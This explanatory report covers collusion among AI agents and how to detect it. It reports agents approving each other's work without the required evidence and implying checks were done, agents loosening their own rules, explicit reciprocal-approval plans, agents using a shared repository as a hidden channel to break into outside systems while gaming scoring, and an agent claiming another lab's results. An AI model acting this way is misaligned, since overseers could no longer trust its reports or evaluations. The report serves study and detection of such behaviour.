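Without the log, an agent scores one point more by rejecting, however competent the other agent is. But a correct verdict with the log scores higher than rejecting without the log, so rejecting everything is not the best strategy in games where logs fit into the messages.

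A simple program checks whether the log arrived. It cuts the log into 50-character pieces and counts the log as delivered if at least 99% of them appear word for word in the messages. No language model makes this judgement, so the agents can't use persuasion to change the result.

The agents never see the new reward, which the training process uses only to adjust the model. The game still gives them the old points and feedback. The training process also gives each reflection the reward of the agent's next verdict, and rewards each step of an agent's own task according to whether the answer was right.

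After 192 training games of six episodes each, collusion fell from 65.0% to 1.0% of episodes on ten task sequences not used in training. Task success went from 87.0% to 86.5%. The margin of error for that change runs from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 4.0, so a small loss remains possible. Crediting the agents' own tasks helped prevent a larger loss. After four rounds of training, a version without that credit solved 80.8% of tasks, compared with 86.7% with it.

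The trained agents received more of the discouraging feedback because they rejected work more often. After such feedback, they wrote a note loosening the rules 32% of the time, down from 78%. When they wrote one, they accepted work without the log in the next episode 9% of the time, down from 72%.

Luo and colleagues also tested games with room for the log. When the complete log had arrived, the trained agents accepted 92.3% of the time, about as often as before. They still accepted without the complete log in 33.0% of all verdicts, down from 47.5%. Many of these cases were less serious than they sound, because in more than a third of them the whole log had arrived in a different format that the strict check didn't recognise, and in a further 27% at least nine-tenths of it had arrived.

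After training, collusion stayed at or below 1.7% when the researchers reworded the rule and when they halved or doubled the length of messages. But these tests all used versions of one game between two agents, with one kind of evidence. Nobody has shown that a model trained on this game would, for example, refuse to approve code whose tests had not run. The method also needs evidence that a program can verify, so it could check that a referee had received a proof but not that the referee had followed the argument.

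### After the reward stops

Cahyono studied pairs of agents that were already colluding. Each pair checked programs for bugs and exchanged two rounds of messages, until both agents had accepted in the same episode twice. Cahyono then saved the pair's history and resumed it several times, changing one thing each time, so that the runs being compared shared the same history. The experiment used 45 saved histories, 15 for each of three models, and 1,325 runs in all.

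The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted without the log:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and a notice announces it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
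| Same penalty, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and one agent loses its memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward didn't collude in any of their ten episodes. So the reward started the behaviour, and the agents' memory of it was enough to keep it going.

The unexplained penalty reversed the incentive. With 10 points deducted, accepting is worth 10p − 10, which is at most zero, and rejecting is worth 10(1 − p), which is at least zero. An agent that simply followed its reward would have gone back to rejecting. Four episodes may have been too few for the agents to work out why they were losing points, since the audit message, which named the violation, had a much larger effect on GPT-6-Luna.

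The notice that the reward had stopped may matter more on other tasks. In a pilot with GPT-6-Luna and database searches, which had only five histories, pairs colluded in one of 25 episodes after the notice and in 12 of 25 when the reward stopped without notice. The main experiment used only pairs that had started to collude within ten episodes, and slower pairs might stop more easily.

Replacing an agent meant wiping its memory. With the reward off, the new agent never accepted without the log, so no episode was collusive. But the remaining agent still did so in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts for the three models, in the order of the table.

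With the reward on, the newcomer soon learned to accept too. Collusion formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15, while DeepSeek pairs colluded every time in both cases. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer ran on a different model. By contrast, when pricing agents trained by trial and error meet a new rival, their high prices usually collapse.

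The effect of deleting only part of the agents' memory varied by model. Without their past messages, GPT-6-Luna pairs stopped colluding entirely, Gemini pairs colluded in 45% of episodes and DeepSeek pairs in 100%. In another small pilot with GPT-6-Luna, agents that remembered only their last five episodes stopped colluding as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. An operator who wants to reset a pair would therefore have to clear its whole memory, including anything useful.

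Alice had been accepting Bob's work without evidence, but this changed as soon as the rule became possible to satisfy. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs could now be sent, and made Bob's work faulty. Alice then accepted the faulty work in none of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, none of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. Agents with no memory of colluding accepted no faulty work.

### A ring, or a sensible response to an impossible rule?

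The agents' situation partly excuses them. They must judge whether a colleague did a task correctly. The colleague usually did, but the channel can't carry the one piece of evidence that would confirm it. Two people in the same position would probably exchange summaries and continue working. The agents also resumed proper checking as soon as they could, which members of a peer-review ring would have no reason to do.

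The agents also rarely protected each other. In a pilot with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked each agent whether the complete log had arrived, and an honest "no" took 10 points from the agent's partner. None of the colluding agents' 60 answers was false. In another test, Bob admitted that some of his tests had failed and asked Alice to accept the work anyway because he had accepted her last piece. Alice accepted wrong work in 2 of 27 cases.

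One experiment in *PROVE* comes close to testing whether the agents' approval depended on getting approval back. It paired an untrained agent with a trained one that accepted without the log in only 8.5% of its verdicts. After most episodes, the untrained agent learned that its partner had wrongly rejected its work. It still accepted in 69.0% of its own verdicts, compared with 72.5% when its partner was also untrained. That difference is within the margin of error, so the agent wasn't trading approval. Cahyono's agents likewise kept accepting the work of newcomers, and telling GPT-6-Luna that its partner was new made no difference.

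One argument for calling this collusion is that the agents could always have followed the rule, which forbade only acceptance. Rejecting took one word, and they knew they could do it because they had done so at first. Their accept verdicts also implied that someone had carried out a check, when nobody had.

In 9 of the 45 saved histories, five with Gemini and four with DeepSeek, collusion began with an agreement in the messages. One Gemini agent wrote "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable", and added that full logs couldn't be sent. In the only collusive episode after training in *PROVE*, an agent privately planned to "simply accept her task if she accepts mine, prioritizing reward maximization", making its approval conditional as a ring member does. The tests with the auditor and the failed tests can't rule out loyalty in pairs like these, because they used only GPT-6-Luna,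 which never made an explicit agreement.

Cahyono treats the behaviour as a reasonable adaptation at first and its persistence as the problem. That seems right, since an agent that knows the reward has stopped loses nothing by rejecting work. But in most pairs, even the persistence looks more like a lowered standard than a bargain. Each agent had separately come to believe that a summary was good enough, and it kept that belief with its next partner. Separating the agents in these pairs would therefore not raise their standards, although it can stop agents that are trading favours.

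### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

AI reviewers can also approve the same bad work even when they aren't rewarded for agreeing and have no contact with each other, because they overlook the same problems. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) measured this with 1,404 past submissions to six machine-learning conferences. They had up to eight models from different families review each paper and compared the results with the human reviews and decisions on record.

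Each model's scores agreed with those of human reviewers about as closely as one human's agreed with another's. But a panel of eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The panel's combined reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that humans raised, and the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans' errors.

Correlated errors limit what a panel can add. Suppose n reviewers are equally accurate and the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is r. Averaging their scores is then as accurate as averaging the scores of

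$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

reviewers with independent errors. If r is 0.3, eight reviewers are worth 2.6 independent ones, and a hundred are worth only 3.3. The correlation in the study can't be read off from this formula, because the human reviewers' errors were correlated as well.

The models then read one another's reviews. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. According to Wei and colleagues, the shared errors lasted through the authors' replies, the discussion and the final decision. The team tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions against conformity, but none both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

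In another experiment, nine models each decided whether to accept a paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they used AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they used the human reviews. Part of that gap may exist only because the conference based its decisions on those same human reviews. Human reviewers can also misjudge a paper, and the count of missed weaknesses doesn't credit the models for problems that only they noticed.

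This kind of agreement fails the first part of the test for collusion. The errors were already correlated when each model reviewed alone, so no model's score could have depended on another's. When models converged after reading other reviews, this was closer to conformity, and again no model got anything in return. Shared errors can also lower a good paper's score as easily as they raise a bad one's, whereas a ring raises its members' scores.

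Outsiders who see only the verdicts may be unable to tell these causes apart, and real conferences show similar patterns. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) finds that reviews of the same paper have become less independent in both their criticisms and their wording. Overlap also rose between reviews that an AI detector did not flag, though some of those reviewers may have used AI undetected. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* compares human and AI reviews for ICLR 2026 and reports excessive agreement among the AI reviews, both on a single paper and across papers. It also found that authors could raise their AI scores by having a language model rewrite the paper, so an author can exploit preferences that reviewers share without needing an accomplice.

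Using different models does help on some tasks. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has several AI reviewers independently examine the same change to a program, then combines their findings. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026), two models from different companies together caught 66.2% of critical bugs in a test, compared with 61.3% for the best single-model setup at the same cost. The cheapest version of the service publishes a finding only if enough reviewers report it, so it can drop a real bug that only one reviewer spotted. A vote also does little to stop a false alarm that the reviewers share. The more expensive versions add a reviewer that looks for evidence elsewhere in the program. In one case, it dismissed a warning about a crash after finding that another file already handled the problem.

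### Plans in text and choices in action

In a team of more than two agents, some members can form a coalition that gains at the others' expense. In a simulated conference, for example, ring members marked down outsiders' papers. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures such coalitions on cooperative tasks, including dividing software jobs among engineers, scheduling meetings, and moving patients and supplies between hospitals.

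Their measure is *regret*, the amount by which a result falls short of the best available one. If F is the team's objective, x* the best set of choices and x the choices the team made with the coalition in it, the team's regret is

$$F(x^*)-F(x).$$

A coalition counts as collusive if the regret it causes exceeds a chosen threshold. Poor coordination also causes regret, so the researchers compare the result with how the same team performs under normal conditions.

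They also calculate each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. The *coalition advantage* is the outsiders' average regret minus the members' average. If outsiders could each have earned 0.30 more and members 0.10 more, the advantage is 0.20. A separate language model reads the agents' messages and scores them from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

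The main experiment gave two agents in a team a private channel. Agents sometimes find such channels on their own. Luo and colleagues report that in July 2026, agents in a security test at OpenAI used a software repository as a shared message board and together broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluator METR investigated and found that the agents were trying to make the scoring program pass tasks that had no solution.

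Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models. When the two agents had ordinary cooperative instructions, the private channel raised their coalition advantage in 11 models, but it raised the message score by a point or more in only two. The researchers read this as hidden collusion, but the evidence is weak, because if the channel had no effect, chance alone would produce a rise in about half the models. A private channel also lets the agents communicate more, which could help them coordinate honestly. In one example, an agent used it to say which job it was taking and to suggest avoiding duplicates.

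When the instructions told the pair to maximise their joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 models and the message score rose by at least a point in 15. But the models with the most collusive-looking messages were not the ones whose coalitions gained most, and the two measures had a slightly negative correlation. The researchers call one cause of this mismatch "collusion on paper", in which agents write messages planning to collude but often don't act on the plan.

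An agent may fail to act on a plan because it coordinates badly or has no useful action to take. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies reached their goals more reliably than coalitions of ordinary departments, which controlled less. A plan that failed for lack of means might succeed if the same agents later got more control, so a monitor shouldn't ignore it. But a monitor that reads only messages would overestimate the harm done so far and miss any coalition that gains an advantage without discussing it.

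Measuring regret also depends on specifying the right objective. In the peer-verification game, a pair that solves 87% of its tasks can expect 17.4 points each per episode if both accept and 2.6 if both reject. Under that reward, a pair that follows the rule has higher regret than one that approves without checking. An auditor would detect the unchecked approvals only if the objective included the check itself.

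## How a population of AI researchers could inflate its own output

The experiments on mutual approval used pairs and small teams of AI agents. Developers now run much larger groups that propose research, carry it out and build on one another's results. If an agent's computing power depended on citations from other agents, a ring of agents citing one another could gain more computing power, use it to produce more papers and collect still more citations.

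### Who judges the work

*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes how Research City, a population of about ten thousand AI researchers, shares out computing power. A human "mayor" announces a budget and a research aim, and a few hundred lead agents decide whether to apply. Three AI judges separately score each proposal, one for its method, one for whether the work is worth its cost and one for its boldness. The highest-ranked proposals get computing power, and each successful lead agent then directs about a hundred others. So far, lead agents have submitted about 150 proposals, of which a few tens became projects.

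The judges' opinion of a plan is therefore what counts in Research City. Lead agents also build a reputation from the success of their projects, and the designers can show that reputation to the judges or hide it. Citations have no formal role in the judging or the reputations. Some agents, called skeptics, compete for funding to repeat other labs' work and never exchange messages with the labs they check. One lab reported a way to train a language model to the same quality with about 30% less computing power, and the labs that tested the claim still disagree about it.

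AgentRxiv is a server where AI laboratories, each a small team of agents, post papers and search for earlier ones. Schmidgall and Moor (2025), in *AgentRxiv*, asked the laboratories to find better ways of prompting a language model to solve mathematics problems, and measured the model's accuracy on a fixed set of 500 problems. Over the course of 40 papers, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.2% when a laboratory could read its own earlier papers, but stalled at about 74% when it couldn't. Trading citations would have gained the agents nothing, because a citation doesn't change the model's accuracy.

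AgentRxiv also used a more subjective score, for which a language model rated draft reports by a conference's criteria and passed on the best one. Some reports contained invented results. Schmidgall and Moor suspect that the rating encouraged this, because reports that claimed higher accuracy probably scored higher. They checked the code and output by hand before accepting any figure.

At the Agents4Science conference in October 2025, AI systems were the main authors and the first reviewers. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that three language models scored 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. Human experts then reviewed the 79 papers that averaged at least 4, and the organisers accepted 48. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average score of 4.23 and GPT-5 gave 2.30, so a typical paper would have reached the human experts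 if Gemini had been the only judge.

ClawdLab's designers wanted to avoid the failures of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where votes alone decide which posts rise. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) report in *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* that votes on Moltbook had made cryptocurrency promotions and anti-human manifestos highly visible. In ClawdLab, a lead agent must check each piece of work with outside tools, such as a program that verifies proofs, before it can call a vote of the lab's members. A strict majority then decides the vote.

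Weidener and colleagues argue that someone who floods a lab with agents will mostly add useful work, because votes can't replace the evidence from the tools. They acknowledge that this protection fails if the lead agent accepts work without evidence. Anyone who sets up a lab controls its lead agent, so protection in that lab depends on outsiders reading the public records. When Weidener and colleagues wrote, only the developers' own agents had used the platform.

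Citations matter more in the plans for Beach.science, an open forum from the same team. Agents there would earn computing power for work that is rigorous, new and useful to other agents, and the team plans to measure usefulness partly by citations. The reward system was not yet running in February 2026, when the forum had 52 agents. The team hopes that productive agents will earn more computing power than they use. A ring could do the same if trading citations used less computing power than the citations earned.

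Citations by human scientists already affect how developers train some models. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) treats citation counts as the judgment of a research community. It describes a method that trains one model to predict which of two papers from the same field and year has more citations. That model's predictions then serve as the reward for a second model, which proposes research ideas. If a ring had inflated some of the counts, the first model could learn to predict more citations for papers on the ring's topics, and the second would then propose more ideas on those topics.

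### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 agents write ten papers each per round, and each paper earns two honest citations, for a total of 20,000. A fifth of the agents then form a ring and add five unnecessary citations of partners' papers to each paper they write. The ring's 2,000 papers add 10,000 citations, which raises the total to 30,000 without any additional findings. Ring papers now average seven citations each, while other papers still average two.

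Suppose also that the operator shares out the next round's computing power in proportion to citations, and that twice the computing power produces twice the papers. If the ring wrote a share s of this round's papers, its share of the next round's papers is

$$s_{\text{next}}=\frac{7s}{7s+2(1-s)}=\frac{7s}{2+5s}.$$

The operator has enough computing power for 10,000 papers in every round, so the total number of citations is 10,000 × (2 + 5s):

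| Round | Ring's share of papers | Total citations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30,000 |
| 2 | 47% | 43,300 |
| 3 | 75% | 57,700 |
| 4 | 91% | 65,700 |

By the third round, the total is nearly three times what it was without the ring. A funder who saw only that figure might conclude that the population had become far more productive.

In the first round, the ring writes one paper for every four by outsiders. Each later round multiplies that ratio by 3.5, because a ring paper earns 3.5 times as much computing power as an outsider's. A smaller ring can therefore reach the same share, but it needs more time. A ring of 20 agents that starts with 2% of the papers would reach 20% two rounds later.

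The ring also stands out less as it grows. In the first round, 77% of the references in its papers go to ring members, who wrote only 20% of the papers. By the fourth round, the figures are 98% and 91%, so the gap no longer looks very odd.

### Which assumptions matter most

How fast the ring takes over depends mostly on the number of extra citations relative to honest ones. If each paper earned 20 honest citations instead of two, five extra would multiply the ratio of ring papers to other papers by only 1.25 per round, and the ring would have 33% of the papers in the fourth round instead of 91%. New populations are at greater risk because their papers have had little time to earn honest citations.

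The link between citations and computing power matters just as much. Without that link, the ring's share stays at 20% and the total at 30,000. If half the computing power follows citations and the operator divides the rest equally among agents, the ring's share levels off at about 48% and the total at about 44,100, which is still more than twice the honest total. Outsiders, however, keep half of the work.

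The example may also overstate outsiders' share of citations. It assumes that honest authors cite every paper equally, but a search tool that lists highly cited papers first would direct them to the ring's papers. If honest citations in the second round were proportional to each group's average in the first, a ring paper would attract 3.5 times as many as an outsider's. The ring would then collect 89% of that round's citations, compared with 75% in the basic example, though the total number of citations would be the same.

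The example assumes that outsiders neither join the ring nor form their own. If all 1,000 agents traded five citations per paper, the total would be 70,000 and no agent would gain an advantage. The example also assumes that the ring's members keep to their agreement, which is likely when adding a reference takes an agent so little effort.

Whether the ring harms science depends on the quality of its papers, which the example doesn't specify. If they are as good as everyone else's, the number of findings stays the same, and the ring harms the outsiders and anyone who trusts the citation total. But if outsiders made one finding per 100 papers and the ring made one per 200, the population would make 90 findings in the first round and about 62 in the third, while its citations nearly doubled.

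*Science Utopia?* (2026) describes a simulation in which language models play scientists and citations are tied to funding, resources and career survival. Researchers could test these assumptions by planting a ring in such a simulation.

### What differs from human science

Papers by AI agents can cost almost nothing. Three laboratories on AgentRxiv wrote 120 papers for about $280, or $2.33 each. At that price, the example's 10,000 papers would cost about $23,000. Human rings have a limited number of papers in which to hide their citations. If nobody limited their output, agents could write five times as many papers and put a single extra reference in each. Research City has already had a similar problem with proposals, when one small call drew nearly a hundred. Asaria and colleagues explain that the work of writing a proposal limits how many human scientists submit, but does not limit agents.

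Copies of one model also favor similar ideas. Asaria and colleagues cite a study in which about 95% of 4,000 research ideas from language models were duplicates. Agents that have the same ideas will probably find each other's papers relevant and convincing, and may cite them often without any agreement to do so. That isn't collusion, but it could still inflate the total if the agents cite near-copies of a single idea as separate contributions.

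*Citing Less Critically* (2026), a study of citations in papers from three language-processing conferences, found that citations generated by language models lean towards older and highly cited work and away from the author's own collaborators. This makes an accidental ring of colleagues less likely, but a ring that has already made its papers highly cited would benefit from the models' preference for such work. The models also produce too few citations that dispute earlier work, so they may be less likely to challenge a ring's claims.

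The most important difference is probably that one person can add agents at will. Moltbook reported 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours, but security researchers found only about 17,000 human owners behind them, an average of about 88 agents each. According to Weidener and colleagues, one researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts.

An owner with 88 agents doesn't need them to trust each other, because the owner gets all the gains, as Peter Chen did with his false reviewer accounts. If the operator gives every new agent its own share of computing power, the owner gains even before the agents cite anything.

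### What makes a ring of agents easier to stop

An operator can record everything that agents write. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) published the full dialogues from Station, a simulated research community in which six agents run experiments and write papers for a shared archive. If two of those agents had agreed to cite each other, a reader could find the message, whereas human scientists can make the same agreement in person and leave no record.

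Logs are less useful when agents collude without an explicit agreement. The pricing algorithms described earlier kept prices high without sending any messages, and an agent can see in published papers who has cited it. Agents could therefore coordinate through citations even if the operator blocked all private contact. Logs also help only if someone checks them, and a company that advertises its agents' total output has little reason to look for inflation.

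Unlike a journal, an operator can also copy the whole population of agents and change one thing. If the agents' citations shift when the operator hides authors' names in the copy, the agents were responding to who wrote the papers. That wouldn't prove collusion, since a famous name can also attract citations. As in the pricing experiments, the operator could then force one agent to change its behavior, in this case to stop citing a suspected partner, and watch how the partner responds.

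Erasing agents' memory could break up a ring. In the peer-verification game, it ended the unchecked approvals once the reward had stopped. Station retires each agent after at most 150 rounds, but a successor can inherit its private notes and so could continue a bargain the earlier agent made. Even a complete reset would probably not work for long if agents still get computing power for citations, because the new agents could learn the same habit.

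Operators can also decide who may talk to whom. Research City prevents applicants and judges from exchanging messages, which removes the simplest way to arrange a favour. Asaria and colleagues warn that letting applicants reply to reviews would reopen that channel. Station, by contrast, lets its agents send each other private mail, though the mail appears in the published dialogues.

### The evidence so far

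Nobody appears to have reported a citation ring among AI researchers. This is weak evidence about whether agents would form one, because none of the systems described above yet rewards its agents for citations from each other. In Station, for example, a separate model checks the final reports against the findings of real papers that the agents haven't seen. The agents recovered 62.7% of those findings on average, and citing each other could not have raised that score directly.

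The closest observed behaviour is coordinated voting on Moltbook. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) covers 30 days of activity by 11,874 agents and identifies bursts in which several agents voted or commented on the same item within a short time. Nearly all the bursts ended within a day. Posts with bursts had about six times the early engagement of similar posts without them, and appeared about 3.4 times as often in the sampled feeds.

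The engagement figure is partly circular, because a burst of votes and comments is itself early engagement. The difference in visibility is more informative, but a good post could both attract a burst and become prominent. Mukherjee and colleagues say their labels are not established facts and that coordination can be harmless. The bursts could also come from one owner's accounts, and the data don't show that any agent expected a vote in return.

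A study by researchers at the University of Maryland and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence gives a reason to doubt it. According to The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void*, the agents did not learn from one another, and upvotes had no measurable effect on them. Agents that don't respond to votes can't be trading them, although their owners could still instruct them to vote for each other. An agent whose computing power depended on votes might respond differently.

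Simulations show that citations can become very unequal without a ring. Ji, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM-based agents for social science research*, had language models play authors who discuss a topic with collaborators, draft papers, search for earlier work and choose references. The resulting citation networks resembled real ones, in which a few papers collect a large share of the citations.

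The researchers then tested two changes to the search tool, which normally showed agents the 20 most-cited relevant papers. One version showed 20 relevant papers at random, and the other kept the usual selection but hid all citation counts. Random selection reduced the concentration of citations more than hiding the counts did. The search tool may therefore do more than the agents' own preferences to turn a ring's early lead into honest citations.

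Ji and colleagues also found that simulated authors from countries with many researchers cited their compatriots heavily. When the team assigned nationalities evenly, the differences between countries disappeared. The same could happen with agents that run on different AI models. If 60% of the agents in a population run on one model, about 60% of their references will go to papers by agents on that model, even if they choose references at random. The simulations used older models, including GPT-3.5, and did not reward authors for citations or test for collusion.

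A single agent can inflate output, as an incident in Research City shows. During a funded project, the agent saw another lab's experiment in the list of jobs running on the shared computers, treated it as its own earlier work and cited the measurements. Asaria and colleagues don't say whether this was a mistake. It wasn't collusion, since the other lab hadn't agreed to it, but anyone who added up the two labs' results would have counted one experiment twice.

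The agent in Research City did not need to organise with other agents, unlike those in the July 2026 security test, which organised themselves in pursuit of test scores. Although the designers had given each lab a separate identity, every lab ran on the same computers, so a ban on messages between labs would not have stopped the agent.

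## Detecting rings in citation and bidding data

Investigators usually look for rings in records of who cited whom or who bid on which paper, because they rarely have the members' messages. Most methods turn these records into a network, with journals, authors or papers as points and citations or bids as links. They then use a null model to predict how many links honest behaviour would produce, and flag groups that far exceed the prediction. The results depend heavily on the null model. One that ignores research fields can make a small speciality look like a ring.

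### How CIDRE finds groups of journals

Kojaku and colleagues found the journal groups with an algorithm called CIDRE (Citation Donors and Recipients). It builds a network of 48,821 journals for each year and counts only the citations that affect the Impact Factor.

The null model first sorts journals into blocks, which roughly match research fields, according to which journals they usually cite. It then predicts the number of citations from journal i to journal j as

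$$\lambda_{ij}=\Lambda\times\frac{s_i^{\text{out}}}{S^{\text{out}}}\times\frac{s_j^{\text{in}}}{S^{\text{in}}}$$

Here Λ is the number of citations from i's block to j's block. The first fraction is i's share of all the citations its block gives, and the second is j's share of all the citations its block receives. The prediction therefore accounts for field and size.

Suppose the journals in one field cite each other 10,000 times in a year. If one journal gives 5% of those citations and another receives 2%, the model predicts 10 citations from the first to the second. Under CIDRE's assumptions about random variation, there is about an 8% chance of 15 or more, but only about a one in four million chance of 30 or more.

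CIDRE calls a link excessive if chance is a very unlikely explanation and if more than half of i's citations to j, counting papers of any age, go to the last two years. It then looks for groups:

1. It starts with all journals in one group.
2. It gives each journal a *donor score*, the share of the citations it gives that are excessive and go to others in the group. A *recipient score* is the same share for the citations it receives.
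3. It removes every journal with both scores below 15%.
4. It recalculates the scores and repeats the removal until no more journals drop out.

The repetition matters because each removal can lower other journals' scores. If a journal has a recipient score of 18%, and 5 points of that come from a journal that CIDRE removes, its score falls to 13%. CIDRE then removes it too, unless it is a donor. CIDRE splits the remaining journals into connected groups and keeps the groups with more than 50 internal citations.

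Kojaku and colleagues compared the results with 22 groups suspended for citation stacking from Journal Citation Reports, which Clarivate now runs. CIDRE recovered 12 of the 22 in at least one year, and it found 10 of those using earlier citation data than the data that led to their suspension. Three standard methods for finding tightly linked communities recovered none, although they returned at least three times as many groups. The comparison slightly favours CIDRE, because the researchers chose the 15% threshold to match journals that had already been suspended.

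Problems with the data caused some of the misses. CIDRE missed one group because the database had left out the two papers behind it, which publishers had retracted. When the researchers put the papers back, CIDRE found the group.

CIDRE also flagged the *International Journal of Surgery* and two sister journals in the 2019 data, years before Clarivate put the group on hold. One reporting guideline had received 483 citations from the sister journals. Without them, the *International Journal of Surgery*'s Impact Factor would have been 20% lower.

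Another flagged group is almost certainly innocent. The *Keats-Shelley Journal* publishes an annual bibliography of its field, and the 2015 edition had 40 pages of references. It gave seven literature journals 119 citations. Without them, each journal's Impact Factor would have been at least 57% lower.

Two mathematical journals had the same chief editor. Of the 126 authors whose papers in one cited recent papers in the other, 107 had never cited the other journal before. A shared interest in the subject doesn't easily explain so many new citers at once, though pressure from an editor might.

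CIDRE estimates normal citation levels from the same citations it tests, a weakness that is hard to avoid. If all the journals in a field traded citations at the same rate, the trading would raise the predicted levels and no pair of journals would stand out.

### Two newer methods

A citation count doesn't show why an author cited a paper. The Composite Cartel Index, from *Trust-Aware Citation Cartel Ranking in Scholarly Knowledge Graphs*, tries to take the reason into account. A language model labelled 205,897 citations by purpose, such as using a method or giving background. A smaller model, trained on those labels, extended them to about two million of the 4.9 million citations among 500,000 computer science papers.

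The index averages six measures for each group of papers, including how densely they cite one another, how often citations run both ways and what share of the citations are superficial. The top-ranked group, the 1,079 papers described earlier, had 8,603 internal citations, compared with about 34 under the null model.

That 254.3-fold excess is weaker evidence of collusion than it looks, because this null model accounts for how many citations papers give and receive but not for their field. If the papers in an honest speciality received 0.2% of all citations and sent half of their references to one another, they would have 250 times as many internal citations as the model predicts.

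Superficial citations, which include both background and perfunctory ones, make up 64.2% of the top group's citations. That is only six percentage points above their 58.2% share of all the labelled citations. The gap from ordinary papers may be larger, since the researchers deliberately labelled many citations from suspicious groups. But the models were given only titles and abstracts, not the sentence in which the citation appeared.

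The next four groups in the ranking each contain about 7,000 to 22,000 papers. These are probably whole research areas, since an agreement among so many authors would be hard to keep secret. The researchers had no confirmed rings to test the ranking against, and they present it as a list for people to check.

Spanakis, Alexandrou and Spinellis (2026), in *Citation Cliques in Low Impact Journals*, compared authors instead. They paired 9,431 authors who published mostly in the least influential quarter of journals with authors who published mostly in the top quarter. Each pair worked in the same broad subject and had a similar h-index for recent papers. Of the people the first group cited, 0.42% cited them back, compared with 0.09% for the second group, a ratio of 4.7. The first group also cited their co-authors 6.7 times as often as the second group did.

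Rings could produce this difference, but so could narrower specialities. The researchers used only five broad subjects, so they could have paired a soil scientist who writes for a regional journal with someone in a much larger branch of the physical sciences. If only a few dozen people study a topic, a larger share of them will cite each other.

The study also flagged 277 authors with extreme patterns, 93.5% of them from the low-influence group. That percentage doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody knows which authors were in rings. The result is also partly circular, since the researchers gave the most weight to the measures that best separated the two groups.

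Small numbers can produce an extreme pattern as well. The top-ranked author had a 100% rate of returned citations because the only other person they had cited in the sample had cited them back. In the largest flagged group, which had 23 authors, citations went mainly to one central person. A ring with a leader would look like this, but so might a professor and former students. Spanakis and colleagues say the patterns are not proof of misconduct.

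Neither study shows that one citation depended on another, which is the first part of the test for collusion.

Identical reference lists are stronger evidence of manipulation. Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Citation Farming on ResearchGate*, examined almost 3,000 papers uploaded by five accounts that they suspected of selling citations. Many of the papers had the same reference list as others in the collection, which the researchers found was rare in a separate citation network. Honest authors would hardly ever choose identical lists, even in a small field where they may cite many of the same papers. Investigators can't tell from the lists who ordered the citations, though, and a ring could avoid detection by this method if it varied its references.

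### Rings in reviewers' bids

Conference organisers can look for rings before anyone writes a review, because colluders usually have to bid on each other's papers. In *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings from Paper Bidding*, Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether bids and authorship alone are enough to detect rings. They used real bids from a 2021 conference with 596 reviewers and a partly synthetic set with 2,483. In each trial, they picked some reviewers at random, added bids by those reviewers on one another's papers, and ran several algorithms that search for groups with unusually dense bidding among their members.

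Dense groups were common even among reviewers the researchers assumed to be honest. The real data contained 13 groups of six authors in which everyone had bid on at least one paper by everyone else. It also contained about 300,000 groups of ten, many of them overlapping, with at least 80% of the possible links. Density alone can't distinguish these groups from a ring that resembles them.

When 10 colluders bid on all of each other's papers, no algorithm's output overlapped the true ring by more than 31% on average. The overlap is the number of people in both the output and the ring, divided by the number in either. If an algorithm names 10 people and five of them belong to a ring of 10, the overlap is 5/15, or 33%.

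Members of rings that the algorithms couldn't reliably find were still often assigned to review each other's papers. In the real data, colluders were assigned up to 30% of the papers by other members, and 54% of colluders had at least one paper reviewed by another member. In the synthetic data, the figures were 24% and 35%.

Larger rings were easier to find. When 14 colluders all bid on each other's work, the best algorithm's output overlapped the ring by about 80% in both datasets. A ring can make itself harder to find by staying small or leaving out some of the bids. Jecmen and colleagues chose the colluders at random, but a real ring may consist of people with shared interests, whose bids look more natural. Zhou and colleagues built such rings in their simulated conference, and there too the detectors confused collusion with shared interests.

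These results concern bids alone, and review scores contain more information. In *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026) delete all the reviews by a suspected group and recalculate which papers the conference would accept. The group is suspicious if its papers lose many more places than they do after deleting the reviews of random groups of the same size. A second test checks whether outsiders' average scores rise after the deletion, and a third checks for unusual disagreement among reviewers about the group's papers.

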